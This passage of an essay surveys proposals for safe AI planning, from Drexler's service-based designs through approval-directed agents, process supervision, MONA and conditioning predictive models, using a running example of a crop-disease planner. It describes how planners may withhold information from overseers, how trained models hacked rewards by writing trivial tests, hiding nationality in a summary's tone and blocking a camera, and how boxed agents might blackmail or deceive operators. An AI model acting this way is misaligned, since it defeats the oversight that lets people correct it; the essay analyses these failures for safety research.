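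Drexler also has to explain why people would go on choosing when AI systems could choose faster and better. He accepts that people will hand over to AI tactical decisions such as missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response loses. Strategy is different because plans that extend over years leave time to deliberate. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades although it provides for very fast strikes. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, he argues, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can still pick one by instinct. Adopting a long-term strategy also doesn't bind anyone to it, since people normally revise strategies as they go.

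Drexler also argues from self-interest. In a 2018 talk, he chose the hard case of military planning. He said commanders would want to see options with different trade-offs among damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and would not want a system to guess which trade-off they preferred. The report concludes that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them to give it up.

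This is a plausible forecast about who signs the plan, but the self-interest of senior people gives less protection to those who oversee them. A minister who wants to keep power over the programme may like Plan B because it removes the board's power.

### What Ngo and Shah made of it

Ngo, who later argued the more hopeful side to Yudkowsky, was sceptical of CAIS. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, he was broadly sympathetic to the empirical claim that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services would stay safe as they improved. He argued that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

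He argued in part that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He accepted that an AI might well have internal modules, but he was doubtful about requiring people to specify or understand what each module does, because systems that learn their own internal structure had usually performed better.

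Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from the process. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

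Shah answered Ngo that a human chief executive need not slow a company down much. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, and the human would check that the result made sense, much as a driver follows Google Maps but ignores a route down a closed road. Ngo replied that this person would be more like a board of directors, able to stop the AI but otherwise leaving it to run the company. The crop-disease board is in the same position, and Plan B works by withholding the information the board would need to know when to step in.

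The objection most relevant to short-horizon planning concerns an "overseer" service, which would combine the others to perform new tasks. Ngo accepted that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded and short-sighted, but he was much less sure about an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale. It would need superhuman planning ability, and probably training episodes of any length, to carry out and monitor complex plans. Its reward for a ten-year programme could then depend on events years away, which would give it its own reason to keep the board from objecting. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such a system could compete, which neither of them could settle in 2019.

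Shah accepted more of the report. He expected structured collections of services to come before unified agents, and he thought it reasonable to predict that AI systems would specialise in bounded tasks without searching broadly for long-term plans. But he expected well-integrated, opaque systems to replace the structured ones task by task, once developers had enough computing power and data. He still worried that a trained system might learn to run searches. In emails that Shah posted with permission, Drexler replied that people had come to see flexible optimisation itself as the problem, whereas he considered it simply useful for bounded tasks, "regardless of planning horizon".

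Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised almost exactly the Plan B case in the discussion of Shah's summary. He asked why a plan-making service told to cure cancer would not produce a plan that caused human extinction and included deceiving anyone who might stop it. He doubted that the service being bounded was enough to rule this out. He imagined someone in a hurry removing the part of the planner that made its plans suitable for human readers and feeding the plans straight to machines.

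Shah conceded that his previous answer had been wrong. The instrumental subgoals would still exist, he wrote, but "one level up", as subgoals of the plan, not of the service that produced it. He felt that this made the problem different in kind and easier to address, though he could not really say why. One possible reason he gave was that the subgoals appear only if someone tells the service to maximise outcomes, and a user could instead ask it to do something "interpreted pragmatically and not literally". Another was that a written plan is easier to examine than a motive inside a machine.

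Shah's reasons are sound but limited, and they give his view some advantage over Yudkowsky's, which treats the step from plan to action as trivial. An inspector can find the separate fund on page 140, but nobody can yet reliably detect a hostile intention in a neural network. However, asking for a pragmatic interpretation helps only if the system knows which side effects the ministry would mind and gives them weight in its score. Being able to inspect the plan also reduces harm only if someone does so.

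Dai then asked what would stop someone from connecting a plan-maker to a plan-executor and giving the pair internet access. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result the kind of agent he was arguing against, because nobody had trained the whole system toward one goal and its aim would depend on each request. He admitted that this "does not clearly solve any major problem". He thought the practical difference was that people could add checks between the planner and the executor, such as reading the plan or testing it against a model of human approval.

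Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, at first thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would have people break it down. After rereading the report, he concluded that senior decision-makers would have access to services that could produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict who else could use them. This assumes that responsible organisations will develop these services well before anyone else can build something as powerful. McCluskey found the assumption plausible, but also considered it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

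### Language models and open agencies

Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models came into wide use. He thought its general picture fitted the new systems well, although he had not foreseen the technology. A single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to particular roles. But he conceded that this breadth weakened his argument that a unified general system would be much more complex to build, and that agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought. He also observed that these models, which have no goals of their own, will readily propose plans for world conquest if someone prompts them to.

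Drexler's "open agency" proposal of the same year adapts the design service to such models. He notes that a language model can produce many different answers to one prompt, most of which people throw away. In an open agency, several generative models propose plans, and a varied set of critics helps people choose among them. Other AI systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors report back so that people can revise the plan. He thinks this suits large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many skills and lines of accountability.

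The goal in this arrangement is part of a prompt, so people can change it without an agent defending it. The plan is also a document outside the model. Drexler notes that the systems carrying out a plan must be able to interpret it, and that people may be able to as well, "with caveats". He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. If the ministry's critics applied that rule, the obscure version of Plan B would do worse than the open one, whereas it did better under the unconditional score.

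Discarding most of the plans offers no protection by itself, because a search for the highest-scoring plan also discards most of them. If the critics rank plans by predicted success, they will keep Plan B and discard Plan A. The proposal improves on the planning service only where the critics look for something the score leaves out, and whether they can find it in a long plan is partly an empirical question. Drexler also warns that the proposal divides up roles rather than abilities, so one very capable model could fill every role. If a ministry used the same model as planner and critic, both might have the same blind spot about boards.

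He claims only that separate roles, small steps and greater transparency would make imperfect safety techniques work better and failures less catastrophic. This is fairly convincing. For example, if the executor sets up the fund as a separate step with its own budget, an official has to authorise it, and a monitor may ask what it is for.

Drexler makes a stronger claim in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay that draws together two years of his writing, where he argues that systems in competing and critical roles can produce trustworthy results even if no single component is reliable. In a note, he lists reward hacking, deceptive alignment and human misuse among the real risks that remain, and treats them as problems of engineering and governance. He also writes that the problem of correcting an AI system "doesn't arise when plans include plans for revising plans".

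This last claim is too strong for plans scored by their outcomes. Suppose the ministry requires a review in year five at which officials may end the programme. The review lowers the score just as the board does under Plan A, so the planner has the same reason to keep the reviewers short of information. Besides setting the date, the ministry would have to specify what information the reviewers must receive and who may change that requirement.

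## Scoring plans by human judgement instead of outcomes

Drexler's proposals all depend on somebody noticing the bad step in a high-scoring plan. In 2014, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested using that person's judgement as the score. In *Approval directed agents*, he describes a machine called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

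For a planner, the change looks like this:

outcome rule: choose the *p* that maximises E[ *V*(the world in year 10), if the executor carries out *p* ]

approval rule: choose the *p* and *d* that maximise E[ *R*(*p*, *d*) ]

Here *R* is the rating a reviewer would give now to plan *p* in wording *d*. A plan chosen by this rating is an approval-scored plan. It can still be far-sighted, because Christiano wants Hugh, the reviewer in his proposal, to give higher ratings to actions he expects to turn out better. But the future affects the choice only through Hugh's opinion of it.

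Suppose the planning service uses the ministry's acceptance rates as ratings. The approval rule then picks Plan A, rated 0.95, over the obscure Plan B, rated 0.9. The unconditional score was higher for Plan B because it also counted the chance of success, but under the approval rule a plan's score doesn't depend on whether the fund works.

The margin is small, though, so safety now depends on the reviewer's judgement. If the planner found a wording that raised the obscure Plan B's score to 0.97, the rule would pick Plan B. This could easily happen if the document's first page gave the predicted chance of success and the six extra points impressed officials.

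Christiano's definition helps here because it is based on what Hugh would think of an action after considering it at length. A ministry with a month and a team of accountants might rate the obscure Plan B at 0.3. But the planner has to learn to predict such ratings, and most of its examples will come from reviewers who had only an afternoon to assess a plan.

Reviewers' ratings also need to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagines that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Acceptance rates have the same defect, because an official who can only accept or refuse a plan cannot indicate a small chance of disaster.

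Christiano expected approval-directed systems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, and people will soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, whereas Arthur would hide it only if Hugh approved of hiding it. This argument is persuasive for short tasks with visible results, but less so for Plan B, where a careless reviewer approves a step that happens to keep the board from seeing the accounts. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a later reappraisal, describes the appeal of systems that would not lie to their supervisors because the supervisors would not want them to, but warns that the idea is much less simple than it sounds.

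### Judging the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the AI research organisation Ought, applies a similar idea to building and training AI systems. Developers build a process-based system from steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step directly, whereas they train an outcome-based system end to end on its final results.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train it on long-term returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor with AI tools to help evaluate them. In a mixed version, the adviser imitates human decisions but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good.

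The mixed version would probably appeal to the ministry, but it could bring back Plan B. If officials accepted any plan rated above 0.85, both Plan A and the obscure Plan B would pass, and the predictor would then choose Plan B because it scores 0.78 to Plan A's 0.72. Ought thinks the world is likely to be in good shape if most advanced systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. That seems reasonable if reviewers have understood every option they pass to the predictor. If they haven't, the predictor can select a plan containing a step they missed, even when it is only used to break ties.

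Process supervision has a practical advantage for long-range planning because developers often cannot train on outcomes. Data on the results of ten-year programmes is expensive or impossible to collect. People already trust some plans without such data. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

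Ought also acknowledges that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all of it on that measure, but its parts may then no longer mean anything on their own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end have replaced more structured ones. Ought places Drexler's services between the two approaches, because each service has a clear role but works toward an outcome within that role. The ministry's planner fits that description well.

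### An agent in a sealed room

A system that seeks high ratings could try to get them by influencing the world around the reviewer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed agent designed to gain nothing from such influence. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, reads the text it prints, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator presses the button to open the door, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent chooses its output to maximise its reward in the current episode. Those rewards are fixed before the operator can do anything outside the room, so power over the outside world cannot increase them.

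The room alone is not enough, because the agent has to learn how the world works and acts on what it believes. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which would fit all its past experience as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would later alter the memory.

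Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory more heavily. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks events outside. A model is harmless if none of its rewards depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent uses only harmless models from some point on approaches 1.

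The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one, that no information leaves the closed room, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The proof guarantees nothing about the agent's behaviour before it settles, and the paper gives only informal reasons for optimism about that period.

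If all this held, the agent would have no reason to give the ministry a separate fund for the sake of its effects in year two. But an official who took the plan out of the room and set up the fund would still deprive the board of the accounts. The agent also has an incentive to be convincing, and Cohen and colleagues write that it will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness.

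They do not regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can experiment until the system works. If a solution is faulty, a better-informed team can go back in, hear a new proposal, and then use another episode to ask for the best argument against it. This procedure is sensible when a solution's faults come to light. Plan B would probably eradicate the disease, but its fault is that it keeps the board uninformed, so the ministry might never learn that it needed to go back.

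They also consider blackmail, where the agent threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Their main answer is that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing outside the room. But an operator who went in to get a ten-year programme presumably intends to carry it out after leaving.

### MONA

The boxed agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical method at Google DeepMind. *Thoughts on process based supervision* equates this method with the approach that Ought and Karnofsky had discussed, which Karnofsky credited mainly to Christiano.

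The method applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening behaviour that earns reward. Such training often leads to reward hacking, where the system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. The researchers were mainly concerned with hacks that need several steps, such as an early action that weakens the check on a later one.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, the two kinds of training favour the action that maximises

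ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + E[ sum of the rewards at all later steps ]

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but must judge the action before seeing what it causes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained by MONA has an incentive to control its immediate situation, its current reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward. The incentive to control the approval still gives the agent a reason to mislead the overseer now.

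In the first two of the three experiments, both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training carried rewards from the last step back to earlier ones.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, its only test was an already sorted list, and it submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward, but the MONA model's code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers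 had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The second experiment was about hidden information. The same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

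MONA reached roughly that ceiling and ordinary training exceeded it. Both kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. The model with ordinary training had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, that model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's was unaffected. This resembles the ministry's problem, because each summary looked acceptable and the fault showed only when the next step used it.

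The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. With good approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. In one run, the agent always blocked the camera at the start, and MONA trained it to stop. When the approval was very noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, closer to the horizons at which they learned to block the camera.

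These are small, artificial tests, and the two with language models have only two steps each. Another experiment, with bidders in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion the researchers had expected.

Farquhar and colleagues also showed how easily a developer could lose the benefit. In the loan task, they replaced the judgement of each summary with the result a separate, fixed model got when it used the summary to make a decision. Training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because that helped the fixed model decide "correctly". Predicted results can cause the same problem. The researchers warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong. If the ministry used the planner's forecasts of 0.72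 and 0.78 as its approval ratings, it would be applying the outcome rule again and would choose Plan B.

The MONA paper ranks six ways of producing approval by their expected safety. In the one expected to be safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the last, the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper leaves to future work which methods give the best balance in realistic settings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to learned approval, where a model has to learn the overseer's judgement. That is closer to how a developer would have to use the method, though still far from a ministry's ten-year programme.

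The main difficulty for such a programme is the size of a step. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one action, and writing the whole programme at once is one action. The year-two fund and the later years in which it proves useful are in the same document. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, so the ministry could request and approve one year at a time. MONA would then remove the planner's incentive to put something harmless-looking in year one for the sake of year four, although the ministry would have to judge each year without seeing a finished plan for the rest.

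### Searching for the reviewer's mistakes

In 2022 Alexander Turner objected to any design in which a planner aims at high evaluations. In one of his examples, designers who want an agent to make diamonds have it choose plans by a smart person's best guess of how many diamonds each plan leads to. In Turner's view, that agent is aligned to the guesses rather than to diamonds. Every evaluator that people can build will overrate some plans, and a strong search over all possible plans will tend to find them. The planner therefore works against its own evaluator, and greater intelligence makes this worse.

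Even if a reviewer's mistakes are random, the top-rated plan will tend to be overrated. Suppose a reviewer gives marks out of 100 that differ from their considered judgement by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If all the plans deserve the same mark, the top-rated of 10 will be overrated by about 8 points on average, the top of 1,000 by about 16, and the top of a million by about 24. A planner with a good model of the reviewer could make the overrating worse by deliberately searching for plans that the reviewer would misjudge.

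The objection applies to outcome scores too, since those are evaluations by a predictive model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a planner that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted future looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. Even a sensible reviewer can then approve a catastrophic plan, because the predicted footage looks fine.

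Christiano anticipated part of Turner's problem in 2014. He noted that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, and suggested having Hugh's approval guide the agent's internal decisions too. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for actions he would misjudge, so the agent would not begin one. This only helps if the agent can predict which ways of thinking Hugh would approve of, and those are harder for Hugh to rate than a payment arrangement.

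Turner preferred an agent that values diamonds themselves. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that an agent's values need not withstand a hostile search, because they guide which plans the agent considers and the agent is not trying to maximise their output. An agent that wants diamonds would avoid plans that trick it into expecting diamonds, since those plans would produce fewer diamonds.

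One reply was that this moves the difficulty, because strong selection gives bad results whenever its target is slightly wrong. An agent may trick an evaluator, and training may instill values a little different from the ones the designers wanted. The designers would still need good oversight to notice the difference. Turner's side answered that designers would at least have only one thing to get right, since they wouldn't also have to build an evaluator the agent can't trick.

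Others doubted that realistic planners search all possible plans. Someone who draws up three plans and picks the best will overrate the winner by only about 4 points in the example above. But a critic pointed out that whether the choice is safe also depends on where the three plans came from. If a developer had trained the planner on millions of ratings, much of the search for pleasing plans would have happened during training.

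Turner's objection is strong against a planner that searches hard for approval. His alternative is less useful to the ministry, because a planner that valued the end of the disease would care about what happens in year ten, and a short-horizon planner isn't supposed to. It might also sincerely choose Plan B, since the fund does make healthy crops more likely and doesn't trick anyone into expecting them.

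### Good plans that reviewers reject

Even an honest, careful reviewer may also reject a better plan because it looks bad. Christiano wrote that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of the decision depends on whichever of them is less able. Suppose the planner finds a Plan C, which releases a harmless strain of the microbe to crowd out the damaging one. It leaves the board's powers alone and has a 0.77 chance of success, but only 40% of ministries would accept it because most officials would think it spreads the disease. The approval rule picks Plan A, which has an approval score of 0.95. The ministry avoids Plan B, but gives up a five-percentage-point higher chance of success that it could have had without weakening the board.

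Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this cost with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until they saw how the game went. A system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it, and perhaps could not have, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the measure of success is flawed, a move that baffles every expert could be brilliant or a hack, and the experts may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

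Scoring plans by human judgement need not make the system perform much worse. An overseer only has to recognise a good step, which is usually easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting system earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. But people can misjudge even plans they understand. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. From 4,388 uses of the plans and 5,584 comparisons between them, they concluded that training models on the plans people prefer does not align the models with what helps people. Unlike the ministry, these users could quickly find out whether a plan had worked.

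Letting the planner explain Plan C well might raise that plan's acceptance rate from 0.4 to 0.96. But the planner would use the same skill to write both documents, and the obscure Plan B's rate would have to rise only from 0.9 to 0.97 to beat that. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make hacks within a single step more likely. The ministry could instead ask expert forecasters for the ratings. They might well see the merit of Plan C, but if the ministry asked them only about the chance of eradicating the disease, they would still rate Plan B higher, at 0.78 against 0.77 for Plan C.

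## Drawing plans from predictive models by specifying a good outcome

The scoring rules discussed so far all choose the plan with the highest score, but a predictive model can produce a plan without that step. Developers train such a model only to predict data, such as the next word in a large collection of text. The ministry could describe a country that got rid of the crop disease in ten years and ask the model what programme that country's officials had probably written at the start. Researchers use the term "conditioning" for asking a predictive model what text or actions are likely, given that a stated outcome occurs.

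### The formula and two cases

Suppose the ministry first asks for an eradication programme without saying how it turned out. The probability that the model gives to each plan *p* is that plan's prior probability, P(*p*). If the ministry adds that the programme succeeded, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(*p*, given success) = P(*p*) × P(success, if the executor carries out *p*) ÷ P(success)

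P(success) is the overall chance of success across all the plans the model might have predicted. It is the same for every *p*, so a plan's new probability is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of success. The model then draws one plan at random with these probabilities. A plan that people would rarely write stays unlikely even if it would work slightly better than the rest.

Suppose that 2% of the plans the model would have predicted are unsafe, in the sense that they weaken oversight as Plan B does. These succeed 78% of the time, while safe plans succeed 72% of the time. After conditioning, the unsafe share is

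(0.02 × 0.78) ÷ (0.02 × 0.78 + 0.98 × 0.72) = 0.0156 ÷ 0.7212, or about 2.2%

With the same estimates, the planning service would choose an unsafe plan every time. Conditioning produces one in about 46 requests.

Now suppose the goal is so hard that safe plans succeed only 0.1% of the time and unsafe ones 50%. The share becomes

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.01 ÷ 0.01098, or about 91%

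The prior is the same in both cases, but the ratio between the two success rates rises from about 1.08 to 500. Safe plans start out 49 times as common as unsafe ones, so unsafe plans become the majority of successful plans once they are more than 49 times as likely to succeed. The prior favors safe plans because people normally write them, but it offers little protection when hardly anything people normally write would work. The alignment tax, or the success probability lost by insisting on a safe plan, is then nearly the whole chance of success. Bensinger's claim that a random successful plan would be deadly uses the same formula, but with a prior based only on length, which doesn't favor ordinary human plans.

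A user can also lose the protection by asking repeatedly. In the easier case, a batch of 100 plans has an 89% chance of containing at least one unsafe plan. If it does, and the ministry keeps the plan with the highest predicted success, it will keep an unsafe one.

The wording of the request also matters, because the formula assumes that the executor carries out the plan. If the ministry asks only what document came before the eradication, the model has to allow for documents that officials rejected. The weights are then the unconditional scores from Drexler's argument about advice: 0.156 for Plan B described openly and 0.702 for Plan B described obscurely. If the two documents were equally common to begin with, the obscure one would get 82% of their total weight. Adding that officials accepted the plan doesn't help, because their acceptance is evidence of persuasive wording. For the formula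 to apply, the request would have to describe a ministry that had committed to the plan before reading it.

### Asking what people would have written

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine this approach for large language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They advise against using a predictor to pick the action with the best forecast, because a good forecast may reflect only how things will look, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of the tampered cameras. They propose having the model predict useful work by people instead. Their main example is AI safety research, though they expect the same problems with any equally hard task. They also assume that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses one to make later predictions easier.

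Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. They point out that this was only a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

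The ministry would have the same difficulty. It can condition only on something the model could observe, such as a final report that the disease is gone, and not on the disease actually being gone. Suppose every successful programme publishes a true report and 3% of failed ones publish a false report of success. About 1% of the reports of success would then be false in the easier case, and about 73% in the harder case. In the harder case, the model would therefore mostly return plans that had failed and whose officials had lied.

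A final report on a ten-year programme would also be dated in the model's future. The GPT-3.5 models usually wrote about future dates as someone in the present would. One of them often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. A model like this would give the ministry a fictional account of a successful programme, written as a present-day author would imagine it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training text with its true date and web address, so that a user can ask for a document from a reliable source in a later year.

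### When the likeliest author is a machine

Their main worry is that specifying an impressive outcome changes who the model predicts wrote the document. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a program. Similarly, a document far beyond what people could write suggests an AI author, and some possible AI authors are hostile. The model might then predict what a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers.

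Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish the requested document. If people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing that document themselves, the hostile AI would be the author about 0.1% of the time. If they had only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be the author about 91% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a request becomes dangerous when people are less likely to produce the document than such an AI is to exist already.

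This can happen even if no hostile AI exists and the model has never seen one's writing, as long as the model gives some weight to the possibility of one. The model doesn't have to be superhuman either. They compare it to a human researcher trying to act as a hostile superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should trust. This is a good reason to distrust the output, but the imitation can be only as cunning as the model's ability allows. A model of human ability would produce something like the work of a clever saboteur, which careful readers would have some chance of catching.

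Most of the remedies make it less likely that the predicted plan was written by an AI. A user could specify that, in the predicted world, a natural disaster had destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or that a nuclear war had set civilisation back but left some researchers at work. But this would not lower the chance that a hostile AI had existed beforehand, and such an AI might have faked the news of the disaster. Developers could lower that chance by training the model only on older text, but it would then lack more recent knowledge. They could also remove AI-written text from the training data so that the model learns never to predict it. Some would probably slip through, and a hostile AI could manipulate people into writing what it wanted.

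Another approach is to split a task into independent parts that people could plausibly complete in a short time. The parts have to be independent because if a user gives the model a year's worth of predicted research as though it had appeared overnight, a powerful AI becomes the most likely explanation. Making many requests also gives many chances of a bad result. If one request in 1,000 returned a hostile AI's work, a user who made 1,000 should expect to receive it about once.

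The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making requests gradually more demanding and stopping when the model's work no longer improves, because going further adds risk without benefit. They hope careful conditioning can safely obtain work as good as any group of people could produce without AI, but not better work.

The ministry's request is modest by this standard. Capable officials and plant scientists could write a good ten-year programme, so a human is still a likely author. The programme could still be unsafe, because some human officials hide money from auditors. Those officials could account for all of the 2% of plans that were unsafe in the first calculation.

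The ministry would have more difficulty using the model to judge the programme's results. Hubinger and colleagues write that if much more advanced AI is imminent, nobody can safely use a predictor to evaluate an action's long-term consequences. They think forecasts of a few days to a week might still be safe, though risky. A plan drawn from what people would write today avoids some of this danger, because the model doesn't have to predict text from a distant future full of other AI systems.

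### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose prediction of a stock market fall leads its users to sell, which causes the fall.

Suppose donors will fund the ministry's programme only if the model gives it more than an even chance of success. The chance is 0.8 with their money and 0.1 without it, so either number would be a correct forecast once the ministry published it. A model that chose between them for accuracy would pick 0.1, because the failure of an unfunded programme is easier to predict than the success of a funded one. The average squared error would be 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. This choice doesn't depend on any later gain to the model, so keeping its training horizon short would not prevent it.

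Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model will consider the influence of its own predictions when choosing what to predict. Those predictions never affected the historical data, so training neither rewards nor penalises considering their influence. If people publish only forecasts they like, the model may favour futures that are easy to predict and only appear good.

One remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, however, so this premise might suggest that a hostile AI had taken over. Hubinger and colleagues prefer a lottery. Users would commit to discarding the output whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, then ask the model to assume that it had given that result. This removes the prediction's direct influence, but other AI systems might still forecast what the model would have said and act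 on that. The researchers conclude that users would probably have to specify a world without any powerful AI, which brings back the difficulties with improbable premises.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Researchers have already built systems that choose actions by conditioning on success. One is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as using the same type of neural network as GPT and learning from records of past behaviour. Each step in a record lists the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. To get good behaviour, a user enters a high future reward, and the model predicts the action that would go with it.

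*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this method can fail badly when chance affects the results. In the paper's example, an agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the training data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never gives exactly 1.

If a user asks for a reward of 1, the model takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and the −2.5 gamble one-third of the time, because those are their shares of the records that ended with 1. The average result is

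(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or about −0.17

although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. More data would not help, since the model has already learned the correct shares. By asking for a reward of 1, the user has left out every record in which the gamble lost.

The ministry could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose 90% of the programmes that officials write keep no reserve of clean seed, and these succeed half the time, when the weather is good. The other 10% include a reserve and succeed 80% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the share with a reserve from 10% to only 15%, so the ministry would probably get a programme that has no reserve and depends on good weather.

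Paster and colleagues developed a remedy called ESPER. It sorts past records into groups so that a record's group gives no information about how chance events turned out. It then labels each record with its group's average reward, so a user can ask for a high average instead of a high result. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1 in the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random, and 0.81 at the number puzzle 2048. Ordinary conditioning on reward scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57.

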